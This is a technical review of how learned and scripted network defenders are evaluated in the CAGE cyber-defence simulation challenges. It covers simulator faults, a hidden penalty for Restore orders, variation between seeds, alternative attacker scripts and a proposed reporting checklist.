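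Even the order of the top two places depends on the mix of scripts. Based on Kiely and colleagues' breakdown, the winner lost about 23.6 points to B-line over the three game lengths and 30.9 to Meander, while the runner-up lost 20.7 to B-line and 36.2 to Meander. The runner-up would have won if the organisers had counted the B-line games twice. Equal weights are a reasonable convention, but they aren't based on any estimate of how often real intruders know the layout of the network they break into.

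### Small changes to the attacker

Meander keeps a list of the machines it has already broken into and normally doesn't attack them again, even after the defender has removed it. Wolk and colleagues removed this restriction in RandomMeander, which picks any known machine at random. It wastes many turns on machines it already controls but sometimes retakes ones it had lost.

| Defender, 100-step games | Against Meander | Against RandomMeander |
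|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | −972.43 | −794.00 |
| Random | −566.41 | −428.16 |
| Restore-only rule | −192.62 | −175.22 |
| PPO with tuned settings | −22.82 | −37.54 |
| Runner-up (voting networks) | −19.45 | −26.83 |
| Two-level PPO (one network picks the action, another the target) | −57.89 | −42.08 |

All three scripted policies lose fewer points to RandomMeander, which shows that the new attacker is less dangerous. Five of the six learned defenders nevertheless lose more points to it, so their decline comes from unfamiliarity rather than a stronger opponent. Without the scripted results, a reader could not tell which of the two was responsible. The added losses are modest in absolute terms. The runner-up loses seven points more than before and still does far better than any of the scripts.

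King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a much larger effect with an even simpler change. They made "sleepy" versions of B-line and Meander that follow the original scripts but have a 50% chance of skipping each turn. In the worst case, the Challenge 2 winner's score fell by 1,982%, making its losses roughly twenty times as large, even though a slower attacker ought to be easier to stop. A fall of that size would put the winner below the restore-only rule's score against the original attacker in any of the six combinations of attacker and game length.

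The problem was the winner's selector, which responded to the slow Meander by choosing the B-line specialist, the wrong defender for an attacker that explores. This can easily happen with Foley and colleagues' four-step rule. Meander needs at least three moves to trigger the rule, one to find the machines and two to scan them. If it skips half its turns at random, it has only a 5/16 probability of making three or more moves in the first four steps, so the rule would mistake it for B-line in at least 11 out of 16 episodes.

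King and colleagues' own defender represents the network as a graph of machines and their connections, and learns one policy for both attackers. The version they tested here did about 50% better against the sleepy B-line than against the original, and about as well or slightly better against the sleepy Meander. In the standard contest it scores −57.30, less than three points behind the winner's −54.57, even though the winner fails against a slower attacker.

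A defender that copes with one unfamiliar change may fail on another. When King and colleagues shuffled the machines' numbering, the same version of their defender fell to −1,950.72, close to a random player. Two other versions, which process each machine in the same way whatever its number, had standard scores of −60.14 and −62.08, and the shuffle changed these by less than 2%. Wolk and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2022. When they swapped two servers and their operating systems in the network's description, the runner-up's score fell from about −57 to −172, while the restore-only rule and the do-nothing policy stayed within a few per cent of their usual scores. The scripts' stability is little evidence of skill, because they had learned nothing about particular machines that could go out of date.

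### What fixed attackers buy

The usual argument for fixed attackers is that they make results repeatable and comparable. Kiely and colleagues set up the contests partly because researchers had been testing different algorithms in different simulators, which made their results impossible to compare. By 2025, Le and Stadler had counted more than 35 published methods for Challenge 2 and called it the most popular benchmark of its kind. If the attacker had adapted to each defender, every method would have faced a different opponent, and a low score could have meant either a weak defender or an attacker that happened to train well.

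Fixed scripts also let researchers check the simulator itself. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) introduces MiniCAGE, a simplified version of Challenge 2 that runs up to about 1,000 times faster when it simulates many networks at once. To test whether it behaved like the original, the researchers paired three scripted defenders (one that restores machines, one that uses decoys and one that does nothing) with B-line and Meander, and ran each pair for 500 episodes of 100 steps in both simulators. The average scores from the two simulators had a correlation of 1.00 and agreed to within the standard error. The second result is stronger evidence, because the do-nothing defender's much lower scores would produce a high correlation even if the finer details differed. If either side had been a learning program, a difference in scores could have come from the training instead of the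 simulator.

These benefits require the attackers to stay the same from one test to the next, but contestants don't need to know them in advance. RandomMeander and the sleepy attackers are also fixed scripts, and just as repeatable. A contest could publish some scripts for training and keep others back for the final evaluation. Held-back scripts lose their value once people have seen them, so organisers would have to keep writing new ones. That extra work is a small drawback compared with a leaderboard that can't distinguish good defenders from those that only look good. Organisers could also improve the evaluation with little extra work by examining what happens during each episode. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tracked when the attacker took machines and when the defender cleared them in runs of two Challenge 2 entries, which shows how well each side performed its role, something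 a total score doesn't show.

### Defects in the simulator

Repeatability also requires the simulator to stay the same, but Challenge 2's simulator changed soon after the deadline. In August 2022 the organisers fixed two faults. One exploit had always failed on two of the office computers, and the defender's first observation had shown every machine as already scanned. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, retrained the winning design on the corrected version. In 100-step games, its score fell from −13.76 to −15.99 against B-line, but only from −16.60 to −17.00 against Meander. Retraining it on the old version reproduced the old scores, so the fixes explain the change.

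Across the six conditions with an active attacker, the retrained winner loses a total of 59.3 points instead of 54.6. On the original leaderboard, that would have put it below the sixth-placed entry, which scored −58.62. The other entries would presumably also have lost points on the corrected version, so this doesn't show that the wrong team won. However, researchers can't claim that a new method beats the 2022 scores by a few points unless they ran it on the 2022 code.

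Emerson and colleagues found further faults, which they repaired in their own version of the simulator:

- The simulator misidentified one decoy as another, and a decoy called Femitter, once in place, never went away.
- Some exploits didn't work on machines that were supposed to be vulnerable to them.
- Only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine.
- On some machines the defender's observations often missed a break-in.

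They think such faults probably shaped the strategies that defenders learned. The Femitter decoy is a likely example. Kiely and colleagues had noticed that several strong entries relied on it heavily, including the winner and, against B-line, the runner-up. Restoring a machine is supposed to remove its decoys, so a decoy that survives is more useful than its designers intended, and an agent trained to maximise its score will learn to use it without being told about the bug. The entries may have had other reasons for favouring this decoy, and retraining them with only that fault repaired would show whether the bug was responsible. A careful person writing rules from the documentation would have missed the advantage, which gives learned agents another way to beat scripts without being better at defending networks.

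### After Challenge 2

The later contests no longer used a single fixed network. Challenge 3, which ran from September 2022 to February 2023, asked for teams of programs to protect a drone network whose links kept changing. Bates and colleagues report that hand-written rules, rather than learned policies, produced its best results. Challenge 4 has five defenders and draws a network of a new size in every episode, so a defender can no longer memorise machine numbers. Rice and colleagues have since audited what its scores measure. MiniCAGE also lets researchers train an attacker as easily as a defender, and others have begun training attackers against the Challenge 4 defenders.

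## CAGE Challenge 4: learned defenders measured beside scripted ones

The fourth CAGE Challenge ran from February to May 2024. In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the defenders protect a military base that coordinates drone patrols. At the start of each episode, the simulator gives each security zone in the base's network one to six servers and three to ten user machines, with randomly chosen services. Four defending programs guard one zone each, and a fifth guards the three headquarters zones. Some of these programs can send each other eight-bit messages. No program defends the network of an outside contractor, where the attacker starts and always keeps a foothold. More intruders can appear behind the defences when a simulated employee opens a phishing email.

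The defenders start each episode with 0 points and can only lose them. They lose points when an employee cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker shuts down a service. They lose 1 point for a failed piece of work in most zones and 10 in the zone running the current mission. The organisers score each entry by its average over 100 episodes of 500 steps. Each entry faces only a scripted attacker, which draws each move from a fixed table of probabilities. For example, once this attacker fully controls a machine and has finished searching the surrounding zone, it is equally likely to shut down services or degrade them.

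Some actions also take longer than in Challenge 2, where every action took one step. Restore now occupies a defender for five steps, Remove for three, and Analyse or a decoy for two. This change had a large but hard-to-notice effect on the scores.

### Two learned defenders on a very long scale

Later studies of Challenge 4 usually use one or both of two learned defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, for comparison. King and colleagues built KEEP using the graph-based approach they also tested on Challenge 2. H-MARL Expert splits the job into sub-tasks, trains a policy for each, and uses hand-written rules to decide which policy acts. Rice and colleagues ran the released copies of both against the standard attacker. KEEP averaged −191.34 and H-MARL Expert −131.34, close to the published scores of −193.68 and −129.53.

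A do-nothing policy averaged −6,592.68. A policy that only monitors and one that alternates between sleeping and analysing machines got exactly the same score, because none of these actions changes the network.

On a scale where the do-nothing policy scores 0 and losing no points scores 1, KEEP scores 0.971 and H-MARL Expert scores 0.980. Their scores differ by less than 0.01, even though H-MARL Expert loses almost a third fewer points than KEEP. As in Challenge 2, the do-nothing policy is too weak a baseline to distinguish good defenders from one another.

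The score for not acting may not be a lower bound. TTCP (2024) gives entrants sample output from the evaluation program, in which a placeholder agent averages −18,386. Unless that sample comes from an earlier version of the simulator, some ways of acting are nearly three times as harmful as not acting.

### A supervisor that knows where the intruders are

Rice and colleagues also built a more demanding comparison by adding a rule that overrides KEEP using the simulator's true state, which KEEP cannot see. Whenever an intruder is on a machine that one of the five agents guards, the rule replaces that agent's choice with an order to restore the machine. Otherwise, KEEP chooses that agent's action as usual.

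KEEP scored −520.29 with a supervisor that had perfect information and −187.32 without it on the same 100 scenarios, although one would expect such a supervisor to help or at least do no harm. The unsupervised score comes from one of the four runs that average −191.34. The supervised version lost 332.97 more points per episode, with a 95% interval from 311.2 to 354.6, and scored higher in only one episode. From these numbers alone, a reader might conclude that KEEP had learned to defend a network better than a rule that knows where every intruder is.

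The cause is how the simulator handles orders to a busy agent. If the agent already has an action in progress, the simulator discards the new order without returning an error and records that the agent slept. It still deducts one point for every Restore order, including those it discards.

Suppose that at step 10 the rule issues a command for an agent to restore a machine. The agent is busy until step 14, and the intruder stays on the machine until the restore finishes, so the rule issues the command again at steps 11, 12, 13 and 14. The simulator restores the machine once but deducts five points.

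The rule issued an average of 401.8 orders per episode, and about 73.8 of them ran. This ratio of one in 5.4 is close to the one in five expected if each action takes five steps.

Rice and colleagues then consulted the rule only when the agent was free. The gap to KEEP shrank from 332.97 points to 5.5, with an interval from 21.3 points below KEEP to 10.1 above it. In all 100 episodes, the simulator carried out the same actions as before.

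| Average per episode | Orders sent at once | Orders sent when the agent is free |
|---|---|---|
| Restore orders from the rule | 401.8 | 74.3 |
| Score | −520.29 | −192.84 |
| Difference from KEEP alone | −332.97 | −5.5 |
| Part due to Restore charges | −364.4 | −36.9 |
| Part due to everything else | +31.4 | +31.4 |

Without the charges, the supervisor improves KEEP's result by 31.4 points (interval 16.4 to 46.2). The simulator's users get more work done because the rule removes intruders that KEEP misses. But even when it waits, the rule restores more machines than KEEP, and the extra charges slightly outweigh the benefit.

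This comparison doesn't fully separate the script from the learned agent, because KEEP still acts whenever the rule has nothing to do, and its own choices account for 35% of the Restores that ran. The supervised score also isn't an upper limit, since the rule always responds with Restore, even where Remove might be enough, and Remove is quicker and has no penalty.

A more restrained version of the rule leaves at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent. When it waits for the agent to be free, it improves KEEP's score by 12.5 points, although the interval (0.1 to 25.7) only just excludes zero. When it doesn't wait, it worsens the score by 12.8 points, a difference that could be chance.

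The apparent harm is clearer with H-MARL Expert. If the restrained rule sends orders at once, it lowers that defender's score by 24.3 points (interval 14.3 to 33.5), but if it waits, it has no detectable effect. An experimenter who didn't know about the discarded orders could have reported that perfect information harms H-MARL Expert. Rice and colleagues drew three conclusions about supervision before they discovered the problem, and all three weakened or disappeared when they made the rule wait.

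### The hand-written check inside the learned defenders

The documentation and the evaluation program's log made this fault hard to notice. TTCP told entrants that agents must wait for an action to finish before starting another, but not what happens to an order that arrives early. Its penalty tables omit the penalty for Restore, and the documented observation doesn't show whether an agent is busy. The log lists the actions that ran but not the points lost at each step, so a discarded Restore appears as a step of sleep and its penalty is included only in the total.

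The simulator's maintainers confirmed in 2024 that it is designed to discard orders sent before the agent's previous action has finished. That design is defensible, but it makes the agent's own record of its actions unreliable. In 2025, Castro and colleagues tested a language-model defender and grouped 499 of its actions by the reasons it gave. In one group of 101, the common theme was that the agent was still deploying a decoy and would analyse a machine in the meantime. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards any order sent during that wait. Analyse has no penalty, so those orders did not lower the score, but counting them would overstate how much the model investigated.

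KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their developers wrote code that detects when an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues switched this check off without retraining either defender.

| Defender | Score with the check | Score without it | Restores sent to busy agents without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 102.58 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 |

The Restore penalty explains both losses. Without the check, H-MARL Expert lost 145.98 points, which exactly matches the 145.98 Restores it sent to busy agents. It carried out the same actions as it did with the check at every step of all 100 episodes. Without the check, the two defenders would be 4.49 points apart instead of 50.89. A small piece of hand-written code therefore accounts for a large part of two scores that readers take as measures of learned skill. Comparing KEEP with a new agent that receives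 only the documented observation would also test this code.

The Restore penalty also affects the comparison when both defenders wait properly. KEEP sends 77.46 Restores per episode, which account for 41.4% of its total loss. H-MARL Expert sends 37.20, which account for 27.3% of its loss. This difference in Restores accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders.

Whether that makes H-MARL Expert the better defender depends on whether one point is a fair penalty for a reset. A reset already causes some disruption in the simulation, because employees can't use the machine while it lasts. The extra point may reasonably account for other disruption, but the designers should have told entrants about it, since a team that knew about the penalty would have written or trained a different defender.

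Published papers sometimes report precision, the share of a defender's recovery actions that hit a machine with an intruder. This measure isn't conclusive either. KEEP's precision is 45.6%, well above the 18.9% expected from restoring guarded machines at random. With the perfect-information supervisor it rises to 65.2%, but the score doesn't improve. Precision doesn't account for how many Restores a defender makes, and each one lowers the score by a point.

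Precision also depends on what counts as a correct Restore. If a Restore counts as correct whenever the defender has seen an alert about the machine since last cleaning it, KEEP's precision rises from 45.6% to 71.6%, but some of those alerts are false alarms and others are out of date. Even a tester with access to the true state has to read it at the right moment. Rice and colleagues at first checked the state just after each Restore had finished. By then a successful Restore had removed the intruder, so it counted as a mistake, and KEEP's measured precision was a fraction of one per cent.

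### Random choices in testing and training

KEEP's random choices, which the evaluation program doesn't seed, account for 88.9% of the variance in its score between episodes. When Rice and colleagues repeated the same scenario with different random choices, KEEP's score had a standard deviation of 59.39 points, compared with only 21.03 for differences in difficulty between scenarios. A few volatile episodes produce much of this effect, and without the five most volatile, the share falls to 72.0%.

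An average over 100 episodes with one set of random choices has a standard error of about 6.3 points. That is small enough to distinguish KEEP from H-MARL Expert, but win counts can be misleading. In one comparison of two identical copies of KEEP, one beat the other in 66 of 100 episodes, a margin that would be significant under a standard statistical test.

A tester must also decide how to turn the network's output into an action. KEEP assigns a probability to every action and then draws one at random using those probabilities. The alternative, greedy selection, always takes the most probable action. Greedy KEEP did worse, scoring −552.22 on the same scenarios where sampled KEEP scored −187.32. Its results also varied more than five times as much from one episode to the next. Rice and colleagues don't explain why. The greedy agent may have gotten stuck on actions that weren't working, because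 the same observation always produces the same choice.

On the scale that starts at the do-nothing policy, sampled KEEP scores 0.972 and greedy KEEP scores 0.916. Both look excellent, even though the greedy version loses nearly three times as many points. KEEP's scores have been published without specifying which method produced them.

Training adds more variation. KEEP's developers released a training program along with the finished defender, and Rice and colleagues found serious faults in the program. As shipped, it trains on a single network layout, which defeats the purpose of a challenge built on random layouts. It also discards 20 of every 25 episodes it generates. No evidence shows that this version of the program produced the released defender, so the faults may not have affected it.

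Rice and colleagues repaired the program so that it used fresh layouts, then trained KEEP from scratch with three different seeds. The defenders scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, and only the last matches the released version. The spread of 126.7 points is about two and a half times the gap between the two reference defenders. Two of the three were still changing when training stopped, so part of the spread may come from how fast each one learned. Still, if a paper retrains KEEP once and beats the result by 50 points, the margin may only reflect a poor training run for the baseline.

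They also trained versions without the busy check, using four seeds. These versions were ahead with every seed after 100 updates to the network's weights, but behind with every seed from 200 updates on. By 400 updates they averaged −707.6, against −457.8 for the versions trained with the check. All versions used the check during testing, so adding it then did not make up for training without it. The original program skips busy steps during training and adds their rewards to the agent's next decision, but the experiment doesn't show which part of this treatment helps.

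### How the references were chosen

KEEP came fifth of 14 entries on the Challenge 4 leaderboard. King and colleagues describe it as the highest-performing policy that isn't a heuristic (a hand-written rule of some kind), so the four entries above it must all have relied on such rules to some extent. This is striking because *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) presents the contest as a test of teams of learned agents.

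| Place | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Winner | −113.81 |
| 2 | Runner-up | −118.46 |
| 3 | PUNCH Cyber, first version of script | −142.72 |
| 4 | PUNCH Cyber, second version of script | −167.25 |
| 5 | KEEP | −193.68 |
| would have been 11 | PUNCH Cyber, learned with PPO | −1,113.1 |

Third and fourth place went to almost pure scripts. PUNCH Cyber's *PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions* describes a loop that analyses the machines in a zone one by one and restores those that contain malicious files. Every zone uses the same loop, and a step counter tracks its position and probably also lets it wait for each action to finish.

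It is less clear how much of the top two entries was scripted. The winning team's defender kept each suspicious machine flagged until it had restored or cleaned it. That is a hand-written form of memory, but a defender described as "heuristic" could also have trained parts.

PUNCH Cyber's scripts had an advantage over most learned entries because the team added information about the files that Analyse finds, which the simulator's default observation leaves out. But the team's own PPO agent received the same information and lost more than six times as many points as the worse of the two scripts. Since the team and the extra observations were the same, the gap probably came from how the agent chose its actions. This result covers only one training attempt and doesn't show that learned defenders do worse in general, since KEEP did far better than the team's PPO agent.

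The two scripts follow the same strategy and differ only in how they receive the file information, yet their scores are 24.5 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Small implementation details can evidently matter in scripts as well.

Rice and colleagues say that KEEP serves as a reference because its code is available. They report that none of the four entries ranked above it released code or trained weights. This appears to be wrong for the third- and fourth-place entries, because PUNCH Cyber's public repository contains the complete submissions. Researchers could therefore have used a stronger scripted baseline, but most compared their new agents with KEEP.

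The choice of baseline affects the conclusions readers draw. A new agent that scored −150 would beat KEEP by more than 40 points but lose to PUNCH Cyber's simple loop.

H-MARL Expert, finished after the contest, would have come third. Its average of −131.34 is 11 points better than the loop's single published score. If the loop's score is about as uncertain as one of KEEP's, the standard error of this difference is around 7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. KEEP scored almost 50 points worse than the loop, which is much too large a gap to be due to chance.

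H-MARL Expert is a learned defender, but it also owes part of its success to hand-written rules that choose between its trained policies. A related version, H-MARL Meta, replaces those rules with a learned policy and has a published score of −181.62. The rules therefore appear to add about 50 points, although with a single score for each version, differences between training runs could also contribute to the gap.

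### Five published tables and a checklist

Rice and colleagues examined the leaderboard and four tables from 2026 that compare a new defender or attacker with KEEP or H-MARL. They checked whether each of the five identified the exact program tested, the seeds and the spread of the results, the scoring rule and scenario, and the attacker. None provided all of this.

In the table for ACDZero, a defender that searches ahead before it acts, ACDZero scores −150.03 points and KEEP scores −193.68, exactly KEEP's leaderboard figure. The table lists a standard deviation of 21.07 for KEEP, but Rice and colleagues measured standard deviations between 49.40 and 83.33 in four runs of the released version. The table also lists precision of 71% for ACDZero and 61% for KEEP, but doesn't define a correct recovery. Either of the two definitions discussed above could change KEEP's precision by more than the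 ten-point difference between the defenders.

The table for HC-MARL, another hierarchical defender, has more serious problems. It compares two versions of HC-MARL, which score −131.6 and −146.2, with an H-MARL score of −181.62. That score is for H-MARL Meta. H-MARL Expert scores −129.53, which is better than both versions of HC-MARL. HC-MARL also uses seven defending agents, while the standard scenario has five.

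The paper also lists about 230 Restores per episode, which at one point each would subtract more than the total loss of 146.2 points reported in the table. Either the reported scores leave out this penalty, or the scored runs restored machines much less often than the counted ones. The paper also tests the version that scored −146.2 without a filter that restricts the agents' actions to machines showing signs of an intrusion, and the score falls to −388.5. That filter is another hand-written rule, and it accounts for the whole lead over the defenders in the table.

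Trident, a framework for generating attackers, reports −202.34 for a version of KEEP that its developers retrained. This is within the range that Rice and colleagues found by rerunning the original KEEP, so the score alone is not enough to tell whether retraining changed anything. The ±1.42 beside the score is the spread across three averages of 500 episodes each. In other tables, ± is the spread between individual episodes, which runs to tens of points, so a reader who compared the two could think Trident's results were far more consistent.

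Shaikh and colleagues, who produced the newest of the five tables, were the most careful about their scoring rule. They counted disruptions and compromised machines instead of relying on the reward, and recomputed the numbers from their own records. But they didn't identify which copy of H-MARL they tested or give any measure of spread.

Rice and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a Challenge 4 score to state five things:

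1. The exact copy of the defender and the version of the code, and whether the defender is the released one or a retrained one.
2. Whether the defender samples its actions or chooses greedily, the seeds for both network and defender, the number of episodes, and what the reported spread measures.
3. The scoring rule and the scenario, including what counts as a correct recovery if the table reports precision.
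4. The attacker.
5. Whether action counts refer to orders sent or actions carried out, how many Restores fall into each group, and whether the simulator received every agent's actions, since it charges only for those it receives.

The first four would improve almost any disruption test, and the fifth matters wherever actions take time. The fifth would have exposed the supervisor's problem, because readers would have seen 401.8 orders beside 73.8 completed resets.

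They also want the organisers to reject early orders with an error, show agents when they are busy, penalise only orders that the simulator accepts, and document the penalty. In 2024 the maintainers said, in reply to a related complaint about the Restore penalty, that they would probably leave the code alone because a change would make it impossible to compare agents after the contest. The repairs to Challenge 2 showed that this concern was reasonable. But the organisers could document the penalty and record the orders that agents send without changing anybody's score.

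The audit covers one simulator and two learned defenders, and it uses a rule in place of a human supervisor. Rice and colleagues did not run a defender that relies only on the documented observation, the kind most vulnerable to the penalty for discarded orders. The loss from switching off the checks in KEEP and H-MARL Expert is only an indication of what such a defender would lose, because a defender trained with the penalty might learn to send fewer Restores.

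The checklist makes scores comparable but doesn't require a competent scripted baseline, so a paper could satisfy all five items while comparing its agent only with KEEP. Rice and colleagues tested their own stand-alone scripted defenders only against a different attacker. Running PUNCH Cyber's loop and H-MARL Expert on the same networks, with several random seeds, would show whether the best learned defender with public code beats a simple script.

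## CAGE Challenge 4 with a different attacker

The Challenge 4 leaderboard and the published tables that rank its defenders use only the standard scripted attacker. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP and H-MARL Expert against Wrecker, an attacker they wrote by hand. On the same 100 networks, both defenders lost about six times as many points against Wrecker as against the standard attacker.

### From the standard attacker to Wrecker

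The standard attacker assigns a state to every machine it has found: known, scanned, controlled as an ordinary user, or fully controlled. Each state has two versions, depending on whether the attacker has already searched the surrounding zone. When the attacker is free to act, it picks a machine at random and draws an action using a table of probabilities for that machine's state. Wrecker has the same states and actions but different probabilities.

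| State of the chosen machine and next move | Zone not searched: standard | Wrecker | Zone searched: standard | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned: try to break in | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| User access: try for full control | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Full control: shut down or degrade services | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the difference is in zones the attacker hasn't searched. There, the standard attacker spends half its turns on a controlled machine looking for other machines. Once it has searched a zone, it does damage as reliably as Wrecker.

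Wrecker also changes how the attacker picks a machine, giving 64% of the weight to machines it already fully controls. To separate the effects of the two changes, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against intermediate attackers that use Wrecker's table but prioritize those machines less or not at all.

| Attacker | Action table | Weight on controlled machines | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
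| Standard | standard | random choice | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| ConvOnly | Wrecker's | random choice | −316.62 | not run |
| Q04 | Wrecker's | 4% | −325.11 | not run |
| Q16 | Wrecker's | 16% | −539.17 | not run |
| Q32 | Wrecker's | 32% | −773.08 | not run |
| Q48 | Wrecker's | 48% | −928.16 | not run |
| Wrecker | Wrecker's | 64% | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |

The new action table lowers KEEP's score by 129 points, and adding the priority for controlled machines lowers it by another 799. An attacker that keeps returning to machines it controls therefore hurts KEEP much more than one that breaks in faster. Nobody ran the priority with the standard table, so the split might be different if the changes were made in the other order.

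H-MARL Expert still outscores KEEP, and its lead now comes mostly from preventing more damage. Against the standard attacker, most of the lead came from the penalty for Restore orders. Under Wrecker, KEEP restores about 33 more machines per episode, which accounts for only 33 of the 273 points between them. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, although scores are noisier under Wrecker, where two identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 89.3 points. The H-MARL run in the table was the best of six, but the lead is still 260 points when six runs are averaged for each defender.

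The reason both defenders lose so much is harder to identify. In Challenge 2, the do-nothing policy's scores showed that RandomMeander was unfamiliar rather than stronger, but Rice and colleagues give no do-nothing score under Wrecker. They did train KEEP further against Wrecker with three seeds, which improved its average score by 26, 72 and 109 points. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, one might expect this training to recover more than about a tenth of the 928 points lost. But the training program has known faults, so this is weak evidence.

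### Eight more scripts, most of them easier

A tester might add more scripted attackers to avoid relying on one. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve for Challenge 4, including the standard attacker. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight of the other eleven.

| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Target A, restricted zone | −98.52 |
| Target A, operational zone | −99.89 |
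| Target A, both zones | −104.18 |
| Target B, both zones | −116.25 |
| Target B, restricted zone | −117.93 |
| Target B, operational zone | −127.31 |
| Combined | −165.87 |
| Standard | −187.32 |
| Failure Tracker | −205.66 |

KEEP does better against seven of the eight other attackers than against the standard one. The six that target particular zones are clearly easier, probably because they attack the rest of the network less. Combined and Failure Tracker avoid machines where they have often failed. KEEP's scores against these two are each within about 21 points of its score against the standard attacker, so the ranking of these three by difficulty is less certain.

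KEEP's average over the eight scripts is −129. A paper that reported this average could claim a broader test than the leaderboard's and a better score, even though KEEP can do very badly, as it does against Wrecker. The lowest score would be more informative than the average, but only if the set includes a dangerous attacker. The three scripts left out of this comparison include two that Masukawa and colleagues designed to cause damage. One of them, Degrader, gives machines it fully controls ten times the usual weight, much as Wrecker does. The attackers in a test set should differ in their goals as well as in where they go.

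### A defender that reads the true state

To test whether Wrecker is too strong for any defender to stop, Rice and colleagues wrote RT, a perfect-information script that replaces the learned defender. RT reads which machines have an intruder and orders a Restore for each of those that it guards, at most once every 30 steps per machine. It waits until the agent is free before sending an order.

RT scores −274.88 under Wrecker, about a quarter of KEEP's loss and a third of H-MARL Expert's. The defenders' actions can therefore prevent most of the damage, at least when chosen by a program with access to the intruders' locations.

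RT is a reference, and a policy that chose better actions with the same information should score higher. RT never uses Remove, which has a smaller penalty than Restore, and never blocks traffic between zones. It sends 73.8 Restores per episode, and the Restore penalty makes up more than a quarter of its loss.

A real defender has to work from alerts, so RT's lead doesn't show that a hand-written rule would beat KEEP in practice either. Two other scripts give a better idea of how much knowing the true state helps. Both supervise KEEP against Wrecker with a budget of 77 Restore orders per episode. The one that reads the true state raises KEEP's score from −1,115.65 to −874.27. The other reads only what the agents observe and remembers which machines have raised alerts. It reaches −1,080.73, a gain of 35 points that could easily be chance. It misses about half of the intrusions, and only 27.9%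 of its flags are on machines that have an intruder at the time. Both scripts waste orders on busy agents, so a version that waited for agents to be free might do better. Against the standard attacker, the alert-based script lowers KEEP's score by 75 points.

More encouragingly for hand-written rules, one written by Rice and colleagues outscored both learned defenders under Wrecker when each was paired with a perfect-information supervisor that waits for free agents. The rule investigates a machine after one alert and restores it after a second, or as soon as it finds a file confirmed as malicious. It scored −372.64 with the supervisor, compared with −427.96 for H-MARL Expert and −490.72 for KEEP. Rice and colleagues don't report the rule's score without the supervisor. Running both the unsupervised rule and PUNCH Cyber's simple loop against Wrecker would directly test whether a deployable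 script can beat the learned defenders.

### Two ways to measure recovered damage

The supervisor in that comparison is the restrained rule that made little or no difference to either learned defender against the standard attacker. Against Wrecker, it improves KEEP's score by 624.9 points and H-MARL Expert's by 414.8. Someone who tested supervision only against the standard attacker could reasonably have concluded that it wasn't worth using.

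KEEP gains more points, but it also had more to recover. Rice and colleagues therefore express each gain as a share, in two ways:

Share of added loss = (supervised score − unsupervised score) / (score against the standard attacker − unsupervised score)

Share of distance to RT = (supervised score − unsupervised score) / (RT's score − unsupervised score)

All the scores are from games against Wrecker, except the one against the standard attacker. For KEEP with a supervisor that waits, the gain is 1,115.65 − 490.72 = 624.93 points. Wrecker adds 928.33 points to KEEP's loss, and the gain is 67.3% of that (the first share). The distance to RT is 840.77 points, and the gain is 74.3% of that (the second share).

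| Share recovered | Orders sent at once | Orders sent when the agent is free |
|---|---|---|
| Of added loss, KEEP | 48.7% (43.7 to 53.4) | 67.3% (63.7 to 70.6) |
| Of added loss, H-MARL Expert | 14.0% (1.6 to 24.9) | 58.7% (51.6 to 64.5) |
| Of distance to RT, KEEP | 53.8% (48.5 to 58.7) | 74.3% (70.7 to 77.7) |
| Of distance to RT, H-MARL Expert | 17.4% (2.1 to 30.4) | 73.0% (65.1 to 79.3) |

KEEP seems far easier to supervise than H-MARL Expert on either measure when the supervisor sends orders immediately, but most of the difference disappears when the supervisor waits. H-MARL Expert's agents are busy more often, so the simulator discarded more of the orders sent to them when the supervisor didn't wait. Rice and colleagues at first took the gap as a difference between the two designs.

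With waiting, the measures still disagree slightly, with the defenders about nine percentage points apart on the first and one point apart on the second. The measures disagree because they define full recovery differently. Under the first, a defender has recovered fully when it does as well as it did against the easier attacker. H-MARL Expert has a harder target because it did better against that attacker. Even RT, with perfect information, would recover only 80% of H-MARL Expert's added loss, compared with 91% of KEEP's. Dividing 58.7 by 80 and 67.3 by 91 gives roughly the shares in the last two rows.

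The second measure is fairer for comparing the two defenders, since both have the same target under the same attacker. The close agreement it shows may be partly luck, because RT is penalized for more Restores than H-MARL Expert is, which narrows the gap H-MARL Expert has to close. The supervisor helps on both measures and with both ways of sending orders, but the claim that KEEP is much easier to supervise doesn't hold across all of them.

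Waiting for free agents also reversed a conclusion about timing. Rice and colleagues compared a supervisor that sends up to 77 orders as fast as it can with one that spaces them at least 32 steps apart. When the supervisors didn't wait for free agents, the one that spaced its orders scored better, −680.42 against −874.27. When both waited, the faster one won by 162.9 points and covered 93.7% of the distance to RT. Decoys still hurt a supervised hand-written defender when the supervisor waited, but by 40.7 points instead of 243.6.

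### Attackers that learn

Wrecker tracks which machines it has gained or lost but otherwise ignores how a defender responds. An adaptive attacker could search for whatever works against a particular defender. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to security. Of these, 23 didn't account for conditions that change over time, and another 13 accounted for them only partly. The most common omission was change in other actors' behaviour, as when a paper uses an attacker that never changes. McFadden and colleagues recommend training attackers and defenders against each other, then testing them on strategies they haven't seen.

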